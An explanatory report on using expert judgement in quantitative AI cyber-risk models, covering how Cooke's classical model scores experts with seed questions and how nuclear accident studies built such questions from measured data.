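# Expert estimates in AI risk models and the shortage of questions that test the experts

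## Why risk models use expert estimates, and what it takes to test them

Quantitative AI risk models put numbers on the harm that AI systems could cause or help people cause. They may need probabilities that nobody has measured, such as the chance that a cybercrime group builds working malware with the help of a language model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a question put to specialists: if a certain coding task is the hardest one that a language model can solve, how likely is a cybercrime group with full access to the model to develop a particular type of malware? "Hardest" here means that the model solves the task more than nine times out of ten, solves easier tasks too, and mostly fails at harder ones.

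The chance of building the malware is a parameter of the risk model. A parameter is a probability, a frequency or an amount of damage that the modeller must fill in before running the calculation. Uplift is the change in a parameter when the people in the scenario have access to a given AI system. If a group would build the malware in 50% of cases without AI and in 65% with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The hacking exercise is a risk indicator, a measurable sign of what the AI system can do. Analysts can run the exercise in a laboratory before any criminal uses the system, whereas the malware parameter describes what would happen in the real world.

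### From one parameter to a risk estimate

Risk modelling has two halves, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define it. The modeller first lays out the causal steps that lead from a source of danger to a harm, and then estimates how likely and how damaging that path is. For an attack that somebody can attempt again and again, the estimate comes from a multiplication:

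expected damage per year = attempts per year × success probability × damage per successful attempt

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives numbers for a ransomware scenario. Crews of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in internet-facing software, copy the data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Without meaningful help from AI, the most likely values are 10 such crews, 200 attempts per crew per year and a success probability of about 10%. That makes 2,000 attempts and 200 successful attacks a year. Suppose, for the arithmetic, that each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is then $100 million a year. If an AI system raises the success probability to 15% and changes nothing else, there are 300 successes and the damage is $150 million.

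Because the factors multiply, an error in one changes the result by the same proportion. A success probability that is twice the true value doubles the damage estimate, however accurate the other numbers are.

The success probability is itself a product of the probabilities of each step in the attack, because in this scenario the crew must complete every step. The most likely values without AI are 60% for getting into the network, 50% for running the attackers' code there and 70% for gaining an administrator's rights, each given that the previous step succeeded. This means 21% of attempts get through these three steps, and several more steps follow. Splitting up the attack lets the modeller consider which steps an AI system would help with, but it also adds parameters to estimate.

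And the parameters are far from certain. The stated range for running the attackers' code goes from 20% to 90%. At the bottom of that range the success probability of the whole attack falls by 60%; at the top it nearly doubles. The number of crews runs from 1 to 40 and the attempts per crew from 75 to 500, so that the low ends multiply to 75 attempts a year and the high ends to 20,000. (Both extremes at once are unlikely. Modellers deal with this by drawing a value for each parameter at random from its range, multiplying, and repeating the draw many times, which gives a spread of results in place of a single figure.)

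### Where the data run out

Modellers would rather take these numbers from records, but records of cyberattacks lack data the models need. Attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes, but estimating a probability of success also requires counting the failures. Victims can report only the attacks they notice, and they often keep quiet to protect their reputation.

The figure of 200 attempts per crew is an example of estimation under such conditions. Murray, Quarks and colleagues based it on three calculations. They estimated a ceiling of about 150 attempts a year from the working hours of a ten-person crew. Dividing reported successes by an assumed success probability of 10% gave 350. Estimating the number of payouts a crew might need to stay motivated, and assuming the same 10%, gave 400. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the working hours. The estimate is reasonable,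 and they say openly that the data are sparse. But both higher figures depend on the success probability, which the records do not supply, so neither is much of an independent check.

The shortage is worse when AI gives the crews real help. AI systems have a short history, and outside researchers often lack access to their internals. Touzet and colleagues add that developers do not design these systems part by part, and so cannot predict their behaviour from the design. Murray, Quarks and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data link a score on a set of hacking exercises to a change in the success probability of a real attack. Controlled experiments could provide some by comparing attackers with and without AI, but they are expensive, and a few are impossible because nobody can stage a realistic trial in which the most capable state hackers go after real espionage targets.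 Experiments also measure only AI systems that exist today, while a risk model is supposed to estimate the risk from next year's.

So the modeller uses expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from experts, with stated uncertainty. It differs from asking experts informally in that every expert answers the same carefully worded question, gives a range as well as a best guess, and knows beforehand how the modeller will combine the answers. A target question is one whose answer the modeller needs for the risk model but nobody yet knows, such as the malware question.

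### Confident and wrong

Two people might answer a target question about how often a certain kind of hacking crew gets into a certain kind of network. A malware analyst says 70% and is 90% sure that the true figure lies between 65% and 75%. An incident responder says 40% and gives a range from 15% to 75%. The true figure, which neither of them will ever see, is 30%. The analyst's narrow range misses it. The responder's best guess is also too high, but her range includes the true figure and gives the modeller an honest picture of how little she knows.

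To the modeller, though, one expert appears to know the answer and the other appears to be guessing. A modeller who relies on the analyst gets a damage estimate more than twice the true value. Averaging the two best guesses gives 55%, still nearly double the true figure.

The modeller probably could not have told the experts apart by reputation. People in security earn their reputations by finding flaws, analysing malware or running a defence well, and someone can excel at all of these without ever having to state a probability and find out whether it was right. Technical skill surely helps with an estimate, since it is hard to judge an attack step without understanding it. But it does not show whether the person's 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time, which the calculation relies on.

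Agreement with colleagues is no better as a guide. If three more analysts join and all of them answer between 65% and 75%, the responder looks like an outlier. But the four analysts may have read the same vendor's report, compiled from attacks that succeeded, and in that case their agreement comes from a single shared mistake.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues measured something similar. For each expert, they computed the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's average, reasoning that someone far from the group should notice and widen the range. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. They help show how people respond to disagreement, but they don't measure accuracy because, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues acknowledge, all the experts might be far from the true value. Comparing two methods of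 estimation has the same weakness, since two methods that agree can both be wrong, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues observe.

To compare the malware analyst's reliability with the responder's, we could ask both of them seed questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the person running the elicitation knows, or will soon know, and the experts do not. Specialists also call them calibration questions or, as in the title of *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), seed variables. Suppose each expert answers ten. The responder's 90% ranges contain the true answer nine times, and the malware analyst's only four times. If the analyst's ranges really were 90% ranges and his misses were independent, the chance of four or fewer containing the true answer would be about 1 in 7,000. A single question could not have shown this,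 because even a true 90% range misses one time in ten.

Cooke's classical model turns each expert's answers to seed questions into a weight, using one score for accuracy and another for how narrow the ranges are. Anyone using seed questions has to assume that a person who is overconfident about them is also overconfident about the target questions. That is plausible when both concern break-ins at medium-sized companies, but less so when the seed questions are only loosely related, such as questions about the price of stolen passwords. A modeller who wants to rely on the weights therefore has to argue that the seed and target questions are similar. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, still lists the difficulty of eliciting well-calibrated estimates among the obstacles to AI risk models that link many conditional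 probabilities in a network.

### Events and conditional rates

The obvious way to test experts would be to wait for the target questions to resolve, meaning that each has an answer against which an estimate can be scored. For example, "Will a ransomware crew shut down this hospital's computers before 31 December?" resolves by New Year's Day, and an expert who said 5% can then be scored on whether the shutdown happened.

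Most parameters in an AI risk model are conditional rates, such as the probability that an attack step succeeds given a particular AI system and type of defender. A conditional rate describes all the attempts that meet the stated conditions, so no single attempt can settle it. In their instructions for estimating attack steps, Murray, Barrett and colleagues explain that the chance of success varies between attempts with the attacker's skill and the target's defences, and they ask for the mean across all those attempts.

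Suppose one attack under the right conditions does come to light, and it succeeded. Someone who initially considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should now be 90% confident that the rate is between about 22% and 97%. If the attack had failed, the range would be about 3% to 78%. Both ranges include the analyst's 70% and the true 30% from the earlier example, so a single observation does little to distinguish a good estimate from a bad one.

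Data from more attacks would narrow the range, but slowly. If the true rate is near 10%, estimating it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes roughly 140 attempts. Public reports of attacks are nothing like the sample this requires, in which every attempt involves a comparable crew, a comparable defender and the same AI system, and somebody records the failures along with the successes.

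The malware question also depends on a hypothetical language model whose abilities end at one particular exercise, and perhaps no developer will ever release one. Uplift is even harder to test, because it compares how the same crews would do in the same year with and without AI, and only one of those outcomes can be observed. Questions about yearly totals of ransomware attacks do resolve, but those totals reflect the combined effects of every AI system in use, improvements in defence and police operations. Murray, Barrett and colleagues make the related point that AI capability and attack statistics change at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a change in the statistics to a particular level of capability.

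Actual losses can still provide evidence against estimates of such rates. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay the same, something in the model is wrong, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues propose treating such a result as a reason to review the estimates. But losses reflect the product of all the model's factors, so they do not show whether the mistake was in the number of crews, the success probability or the damage per attack, or which expert made it.

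### Close enough and soon enough

If the answers to a risk model's own questions hardly ever become known, the modeller has to test experts on related questions whose answers do. An expert can forecast the next AI system's score on a set of hacking exercises, the result of an experiment that compares people working with and without AI, or the losses that insurers will report for the year. The modeller then has to argue, case by case, how well a record on such questions carries over to the malware question. Benchmark scores are available quickly but describe an AI system in a test environment. A count of real attacks is closer to what the risk model needs, though compiling it may take years, if anyone does it at all.

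Seed questions need to resolve quickly because AI systems improve quickly. On Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking exercises, Murray, Quarks and colleagues give reference figures of about 20% of tasks solved for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI system from February 2025, and about 60% for its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was available by October of that year. Experts may need up to a month of part-time work to give their estimates for a single risk model. If the seed questions then take two years to resolve, the modeller learns which experts to trust about AI systems that few people still use.

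Performance weighting combines experts' estimates using weights computed from their answers to seed questions. Whether it can work for AI risk therefore depends on whether anyone can test the experts on something close enough to these parameters, and soon enough for the modeller to use the result.

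## How Cooke's classical model turns seed questions into weights

Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology set out the classical model in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The name refers to classical statistics. The modeller treats an expert's stated ranges as a hypothesis, tests it against the true answers to the seed questions, and gives the expert more weight the better it fits those answers. Hanea and Nane (2021) explain the whole procedure in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, and most of it needs only counting and logarithms.

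### Scoring accuracy

Experts answer seed questions and target questions in the same form, usually with three numbers: the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert sees a 5% chance that the true answer is below the 5% quantile and a 5% chance that it is above the 95% quantile, so the two mark the ends of the expert's 90% range. The 50% quantile, or median, is the expert's best guess, with even odds that the true answer is above or below it.

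The three numbers cut the possible answers into four intervals, and by naming them the expert has given these intervals the probabilities

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The modeller then takes the true answers to the seed questions and counts how many fell into each interval. Dividing by the number of questions gives four observed shares, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). An overconfident expert has too many answers in the outer intervals, and someone who habitually guesses too low has too many above the median. The gap between s and p is their relative information:

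I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty interval adds zero to the sum. I(s, p) is zero when the shares match exactly and increases as they differ more.

Some gap will appear by luck even if the expert's quantiles are perfect, so the modeller asks how often luck alone would produce a gap at least this large. If there are N seed questions and their answers are independent, the quantity 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a standard distribution, the chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. (Four shares that must add up to 1 leave three free to vary.) This gives the expert's score:

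statistical accuracy = the probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N·I(s, p)

The calibration score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. It assumes that an expert's errors on different seed questions are independent. Questions that experts tend to get wrong together violate this assumption, which is a particular worry for questions about AI.

### Three experts, ten seed questions

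The incident responder and the malware analyst from the earlier example each answer ten seed questions. So does a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their own networks.

Of the ten true answers, one falls below the responder's 5% quantile, four between that and her median, four between her median and her 95% quantile, and one above her 95% quantile. Her relative information is 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044. Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 0.89, and a chi-squared variable exceeds that with probability 0.83.

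The analyst's counts are 3, 2, 2, 3, so his 90% ranges contain only four of the ten answers. His relative information is 0.751. Multiplying it by 20, twice the number of questions, gives 15.0, which corresponds to a statistical accuracy of about 0.002. The tester has counts of 2, 4, 3, 1 and a statistical accuracy of 0.31.

With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83. An expert whose 90% ranges contain nine of the ten answers, split five and four around the medians, scores only 0.68, even though 90% ranges should contain nine answers in ten. This is because the test counts answers below and above the ranges separately. The expected count is half an answer on each side, and since counts must be whole numbers, the closest match has one answer on each side. A score of 1 requires at least 20 questions, with one answer below the expert's range, nine between the lower end and the median,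 nine between the median and the upper end, and one above the range.

The chi-squared distribution is only an approximation, crude at the top of the scale but good enough for identifying a bad record. Hanea and Nane simulated the test for perfect experts and found that the distribution fit poorly with ten seed questions and well with 100. For the responder, the exact probability is 1, because no set of ten answers comes closer to p than hers. For the analyst, the exact probability is about 0.0015, compared with the approximation's 0.0018. The exact figure is larger than the 1 in 7,000 of the earlier example because it also counts other ways of straying from p, such as all ten answers falling just below the medians.

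Hanea and Nane therefore advise against reading much into differences between good scores. In their example, two experts give identical ranges on ten questions, but one also gets four medians exactly right. The expert with the exact medians scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because the model counts an answer equal to the median as lying in the interval below it. They suggest treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good. So the difference between the responder and the tester means little, but the analyst's score is strong evidence that his ranges are too narrow.

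### Scoring information

An expert could achieve good statistical accuracy with ranges too wide to be useful, so the information score measures how far the expert has narrowed down the answer within a set range. For each question, the modeller sets this range by taking the span from the lowest to the highest quantile any expert gave, extending it to include the true answer if that is known, and adding 10% at each end. For a percentage, the modeller can use 0 to 100 instead.

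The modeller then turns the three quantiles into a full distribution by spreading the probability of each interval evenly across it. The comparison is with a flat distribution over the whole span, which represents knowing nothing. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of the span that the four intervals take up, then

information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

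When the experts' answers spread over more than about four powers of ten, the modeller does the same on a logarithmic scale.

On the earlier target question about break-ins, the analyst's quantiles were 65%, 70% and 75%. They split the range from 0 to 100% into intervals that cover 0.65, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.25 of it, which gives him an information score of 1.77. The responder's quantiles of 15%, 40% and 75% give a score of 0.24. If the tester answers 10%, 25% and 50%, the tester's score is 0.61.

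The information score depends on how an expert distributes probability within a range, as well as on the range's width. Hanea and Nane compare an expert whose quantiles are 40, 50 and 60 with one whose quantiles are 15, 17 and 75. The second range is three times as wide, but the two scores are almost equal because the second expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. The score also depends on the rest of the panel, whose answers help set the span, so information scores from different studies are not strictly comparable.

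### From two scores to one weight

An expert's overall information score is the average over the seed questions. (Aspinall (2013), in *Expert Elicitation*, a set of lecture slides, averages over the target questions as well.) The weight is then proportional to a product:

weight ∝ statistical accuracy × information, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cutoff

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that each expert's average over the seed questions equals the information score on the target question.

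| Expert | Counts | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight without cutoff | Weight with the analyst cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident responder | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 51% | 51% |
| Penetration tester | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 48% | 49% |
| Malware analyst | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.77 | 0.003 | 1% | 0% |

The analyst's information score is seven times the responder's, but his statistical accuracy is about 460 times lower, so he gets almost no weight. According to Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* (2018), information scores within a study usually differ by a factor of about three, while statistical accuracy differs by several powers of ten. An expert therefore cannot make up for low statistical accuracy by being precise. Information matters mainly between experts with similar statistical accuracy, such as the responder and the tester.

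If the responder and the tester had the same information score, she would receive 73% of their combined weight because their calibration scores differ, at 0.83 against 0.31. Hanea and Nane say such a difference should not count for much, but the formula uses the scores at face value.

To set the cutoff, the modeller tries each expert's statistical accuracy in turn, since only these values change which experts are included. With three experts, this gives three combinations: everyone, everyone except the analyst, and the responder alone. The modeller works out how each combination would have answered the seed questions, scores those answers the same way as an expert's, and keeps the cutoff whose combination has the highest product of the two scores. Suppose that in the example the best combination is the responder and the tester.

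The optimisation often gives weight to very few experts. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 and found that in 15 of them, one expert received all the weight when each expert's weight was kept the same across all questions. In another study they describe, of what invasive species cost the Great Lakes region, nine experts answered 13 seed questions. Their statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 to less than two billionths. Two experts received weights of 0.65 and 0.35, and the other seven received none, though all nine had strong credentials.

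Experts with zero weight still affect the result, because their quantiles help set the span for each question. In a study of melting ice sheets that Hanea and Nane discuss, removing one such expert altogether lowered the statistical accuracy of the combination from 0.7 to 0.3.

The weights in the table are global weights, which stay the same for every question. With item-specific weights, the modeller multiplies statistical accuracy by the information score on the question at hand instead of the average score. Suppose the tester knows little about a second target question and answers 10%, 45% and 90%. His information score is 0.04, and if the responder's is again 0.24, the tester's weight drops from 49% to about 6%. Experts can therefore lower their own weight on questions they know less about, but only if they recognise those questions and widen their ranges. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary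 Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, reports anecdotal evidence that experts get better at this with training.

### Averaging distributions

The modeller takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions. The responder gives a 50% chance that the true rate is below 40%, and the tester gives 77%. With weights of 51% and 49%, the combined chance is 63%. Doing this for every possible rate gives a full distribution, with quantiles of 11%, 33% and 73%. Weighting all three experts equally would have given 12%, 46% and 75%. The true rate in the example was 30%, so performance weighting gives the closer median. But the numbers are invented, and evidence from real studies is needed to show whether the weights help in practice.

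It would be simpler to average the quantiles themselves. The trouble with this is easiest to see with equal weights for just the responder and the analyst. Averaging their quantiles gives 40%, 55% and 75%, and the resulting range misses the true rate. Averaging their distributions gives 17%, 66% and 75%, and the range contains it. An average of quantiles produces a range of average width no matter how far apart the experts are, so their disagreement disappears from the result. An average of distributions keeps the disagreement as uncertainty, which is what a risk model needs. (It isn't better in every respect. The median of 66% is further from the truth than 55%, because the analyst has packed so much probability between 65% and 75%.)

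Some statisticians prefer to average experts' quantiles because the resulting ranges are narrower. When Colson and Cooke averaged quantiles with equal weights in the 33 studies, the statistical accuracy of the combination fell below 0.05 in 18 of them. When distributions were averaged with equal weights instead, the lowest value was 0.04. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that combining quantiles adds more prediction error under equal weighting than under performance weighting. This makes sense if performance weighting has already removed the most overconfident experts.

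### Why honest answers pay

If experts know how the modeller will score them, they may change their answers to gain weight. A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts get their highest expected score only by stating what they believe. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) shows that plausible rules can fail this test. In its example, an expert's score is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurs, which rewards exaggeration. An expert who believes that three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% has an expected score of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 if they report this honestly, but 0.5 if they claim to be certain of the first outcome.

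The information score would have the same defect on its own, because anybody can raise it by moving the quantiles closer together. Multiplying it by statistical accuracy removes the incentive to do this in the long run. Suppose an expert shrinks her honest 90% ranges until she expects them to contain only 60% of the answers. For a bell-shaped distribution, that cuts the width by about half and adds roughly 0.6 to her information score. But she should then expect shares near 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. With ten questions, counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 give a statistical accuracy of 0.10. With 30 questions and the same shares, it is 0.0003, and it keeps falling towards zero as questions are added. If she had kept her honest ranges, she would expect 2N·I(s, p) to stay at around 3 however many questions there were.

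Cooke proves the general result for independent answers, provided the information score stays between two fixed positive limits. The proof also requires a cutoff above zero, which is why the model has one. It doesn't specify where the cutoff should be, so the modeller can choose it by optimisation. Cooke argues against searching directly for the weights that give the combination the best score, because on real data such weights generally fail to reflect how well each expert did, and experts could tilt their answers to get the result they want.

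Under this rule, exaggerating confidence is likely to hurt an expert over many questions. But in a study with only ten, an expert who narrows her ranges a little may get lucky and gain from it.

### What makes a good seed question

The relevance of the weights depends on the seed questions. Almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, don't work as seed questions. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better on them than other people, and that performance on them does not predict performance in the expert's own field. A seed question should require the same kind of reasoning as the target questions, including weighing several sources of uncertainty. Hanea and Nane also want it to have the same format, and they warn against testing memory.

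Hanea and Nane also classify seed questions by subject and time. A seed question can be on the same subject as the target questions or an adjacent one, and its answer can be a future value or a past value that the experts don't know. They consider questions about future values on the same subject most desirable and questions about past values on an adjacent subject a last resort, with the other two combinations in between and most common in practice.

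For a study about vaccination rates in Europe in 2030, for example, the modeller could hold the elicitation in November and ask about figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December. For a study of *Salmonella* infections, the modeller could take the answers from confidential reports on past outbreaks. These seed questions are in the same field as the target question if it concerns the provinces covered by the reports, and arguably in an adjacent field if it concerns the whole European Union. For a parasite newly found in one species of oyster, where there are no data, the modeller can ask about the same parasite in another species.

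In the Great Lakes study, the seed questions asked about fish catches, days of sport fishing and similar quantities for 2006, which had not yet appeared in official reports. The target questions asked about the same quantities in 2025, and about what they would have been if ships had never brought in invasive species. As with uplift, nobody can observe the alternative, but the modellers could still test their experts on what actually happened.

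If a seed question asks about a past measurement that nobody has published, the experts can receive their scores on the day they respond, because the answer already exists. The test requires only that the experts don't know the answer, so it doesn't matter whether the event has happened yet. To keep the answers secret, the reading material must not contain them, and specialists who help to write the questions cannot serve on the panel. Hanea and Nane add that experts who take part remotely should answer such questions in a live session with the person running the elicitation. This precaution is unnecessary if all the answers lie in the future.

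### How many seed questions

Cooke's book recommended 8 to 10 seed questions for uncertain quantities, regardless of the number of target questions. Most of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed used 10, and all used between 7 and 17. Cooke and Goossens describe a higher range, 10 to 30, as typical, and Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or longer with up to 35 target questions. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that they base this figure on experience, not on studies of how experts behave or tire.

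*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites an argument by Bolger and Rowe that ten questions cannot establish whether an expert is well calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. That is a much finer distinction than the classical model needs to spot the malware analyst. Still, Cooke and Goossens give the rule of thumb that even with 20 seed questions, removing one can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of two, and they recommend always checking how much the result depends on any one question.

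### Yes-or-no questions

Everything so far assumes that the answer to a seed question is a quantity, such as a percentage, a cost or a number of days. A success probability also counts because, as Cooke and Goossens point out, the share of cases in which something happens can take any value from 0 to 1, so an expert can give quantiles for it. Quantiles work less well for small counts. If an expert's best guess is one incident, the only lower value available for the 5% quantile is zero, and the method would then assign a 5% chance to fewer than zero incidents.

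For a yes-or-no question such as "Will this company report a ransomware attack this year?", the expert gives a single probability, so there are no intervals for the answer to fall into. One way to score such answers is the Brier score, long used for rain forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and lower is better. An expert who said 20% scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does.

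To measure the equivalent of statistical accuracy for yes-or-no questions, the modeller groups them by the probability the expert gave. About a fifth of the events she gave 20% should happen, and the modeller can measure the gap in each group with relative information, as before. Each group has to be large. If ten independent events each have a 20% chance, four or more will happen 12% of the time, so an expert who sees four happen may still have been exactly right. Hanea and Nane note that Cooke's book includes a version of the model for yes-or-no questions, which replaces the information score with a different measure. This version needs many more seed questions, few studies have used it, and Excalibur, the standard software for the classical model, does not include it. They also advise against mixing yes-or-no and quantile questions in one study, so a modeller who wants quantiles for success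 probabilities cannot fill out a short list of seed questions with yes-or-no forecasts.

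## How nuclear studies drew seed questions from measured data

Nuclear safety analysts ran into the same shortage of data decades before anyone modelled AI risk. They needed probabilities for accidents that had hardly ever happened, so they asked experts. The Rasmussen Report, a 1975 US study of reactor accidents, printed the experts' raw estimates, which showed how far apart they were. The method for turning those estimates into final distributions is less clear, and Roger Cooke calls it "rather inscrutable" in *Building on Foundations*, an interview by Nane and Hanea (2021).

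A later study, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* of 1990, known to specialists as NUREG-1150, covered five American power plants. One of its panels dealt with what happens inside the reactor vessel once the core overheats, and considered six issues, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*. They included whether the heat would rupture steam generator tubes, and whether it would break a large coolant pipe before the molten core broke through the vessel.

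*Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) describes the principles behind the method, which responded to earlier criticism of how risk analysts used experts. The analysts should recruit people with diverse opinions, train them to avoid common biases in judging probabilities, and document everything. These precautions are sensible, but they don't show whether an expert's ranges are any good. Cooke describes a generation of studies after the Rasmussen Report in which analysts recorded the experts' reasoning and then gave everyone equal weight. In the next generation, in which Cooke took part, analysts measured the experts' performance. NUREG-1150 appears to belong to the equal-weight generation. If so, its experts' accuracy didn't affect their weights.

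### Asking only for measurable quantities

In 1991 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the European Commission began a joint study of two computer programs, the American MACCS and the European COSYMA. Both predict how the wind carries radioactive material that escapes from a reactor, how much settles on the ground, how much gets into food and how many people fall ill. In earlier studies, developers of such programs had mostly supplied the uncertainty ranges for the inputs themselves, but the joint study turned to specialists in each field. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes*, count eight panels, 68 experts and 1,920 questions.

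The organisers built on the NUREG-1150 procedure. Training typically took two days. The experts then had 6 to 10 weeks to prepare their answers, using any models they liked, and had to explain their reasoning in writing. Most panels met again to compare approaches without revealing their numbers. Each expert then settled on final quantiles in an individual session.

One rule of the study matters a great deal for seed questions. The organisers asked only for quantities that somebody could, at least hypothetically, measure. Many inputs to the two programs fail this test. For example, the programs calculate how far a plume spreads sideways as it drifts downwind with the formula

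spread at distance x = a · x^b

Nobody can measure a directly. Its unit is metres to the power 1 − b, and analysts choose its value to fit the curve to the data. But experts on the atmosphere have seen many measured plumes, so the analysts asked them for the spread at several distances and calculated a and b from their answers. If an expert expects a spread of 100 metres at 1 kilometre and 700 metres at 10 kilometres, then b is log₁₀ 7, or about 0.845, and a is 100 divided by 1000^0.845, or about 0.29. When experts give ranges instead of single numbers, the analysts have to find a joint distribution for a and b that reproduces those ranges at every distance. Cooke and Goossens, whose procedures guide grew out of the joint study, call this probabilistic inversion.

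The institutes that built and maintained models of how radioactivity moves through soil, plants and animals could not supply anyone able to put ranges on the models' transfer coefficients. The analysts instead asked how long half of the radioactive material would take to sink past a given depth in the soil, rather than what share of it moves from one layer to the next in a short interval.

If a target question concerns something measurable, someone may already have measured it under other conditions. If that measurement is unpublished, it can serve as a seed question.

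### From a tracer release to a score

Scientists study how wind spreads pollution by releasing an easily detected substance and sampling the air downwind. The programs take their values for a and b from these tracer experiments. Researchers can also use the experiments to test experts. The following example combines an invented release with a range that the joint study's dispersion panel actually gave.

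Suppose a field crew releases 10 kilograms of tracer gas over one hour, in weather that mixes the air strongly. A sampler 3 kilometres away, on the centreline of the plume, records an average of 2.5 micrograms per cubic metre during that hour. Multiplying this average by 3,600 seconds gives a total exposure of 0.009 gram-seconds per cubic metre. Dividing by the 10,000 grams released gives 9 × 10⁻⁷ seconds per cubic metre. This ratio does not depend on how much gas the crew used, so it can also describe a reactor accident.

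The analyst then writes the question in the same form as the panel's target questions. The analyst gives the change of temperature with height, the wind speed, how much the wind direction varies, the roughness of the ground, the height of the release and the sampling time, then asks for the concentration ratio at 3 kilometres. The analyst leaves out who ran the experiment, because an expert in a small field might recognise it, and Cooke and Goossens advise keeping the source out of the elicitation. They also recommend that the analyst not know the answers while questioning the experts.

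For an accident in this kind of weather, the panel's equally weighted quantiles were 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The measured ratio lies between the median and the 95% quantile, so it adds one to the count for that interval. The counts from all 23 of the dispersion panel's seed questions determine the score for statistical accuracy.

Experts' errors on seed questions from the same release tend to be related. Suppose samplers at five distances supply five questions. If the wind was steadier that day than the experts assumed, all five readings will probably be high, and an expert who misses one will miss the others. Cooke and Goossens allow several questions from the same experiment as long as there are enough other experiments, and they ask for at least ten seed questions in each subfield. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes a Dutch study of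 dike failures that had 47 measured water levels, several from each measuring station. Cooke and Goossens scored its experts as if there had been only 10 measurements.

### How the panels scored

Three research institutes helped to develop the seed questions for the joint study: Britain's National Radiological Protection Board, the Karlsruhe research centre in Germany and the Dutch energy research centre. For dry deposition, meaning the settling of particles and vapours without rain, the seed questions asked about measured deposition velocities. The British board supplied both the questions and the experts for the soil panel. The 2008 review by Cooke and Goossens gives these results for the joint study:

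| Panel | Experts | Seed questions | Statistical accuracy, performance weighting | Statistical accuracy, equal weighting | Information, performance weighting | Information, equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric dispersion | 8 | 23 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.09 | 0.86 |
| Dry deposition | 8 | 14 | 0.52 | 0.001 | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Wet deposition | 7 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Transfer to animals | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 2.70 | 1.78 |
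| Transfer through soil and plants | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Dose inside the body | 8 | 55 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Early health effects | 9 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Performance weighting has higher statistical accuracy than equal weighting in every row except soil, and its distributions are usually narrower. But the comparison favors performance weighting because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to test the result. The difference in accuracy also varies by panel. In one of two earlier Dutch panels on dispersion, each with 36 seed questions, accuracy was 0.68 under performance weighting and 0.71 under equal weighting. In the other, the figures were 0.69 and 0.32.

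The equal-weight score for dry deposition reflects combined medians that were mostly too low. Of the 14 measured velocities, 13 were above the combined median. If the medians had been right and the errors independent, 13 or more would be above them only about once in 1,100 tries. So the panel as a whole expected material to settle more slowly than it does. Performance weighting avoided this by giving one expert all the weight, as it also did on the animal panel. That may well be the best use of the answers, but it makes the result depend on one person, chosen on the basis of 14 questions.

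The early-health panel, by contrast, shows that a panel can be useful even if none of its members deserves much trust alone. The best of its nine experts had a statistical accuracy of only 0.0001, yet equal weighting reached 0.07 and performance weighting 0.23. Each expert's ranges were badly off, but the average of their distributions was wider, so it contained more of the true answers.

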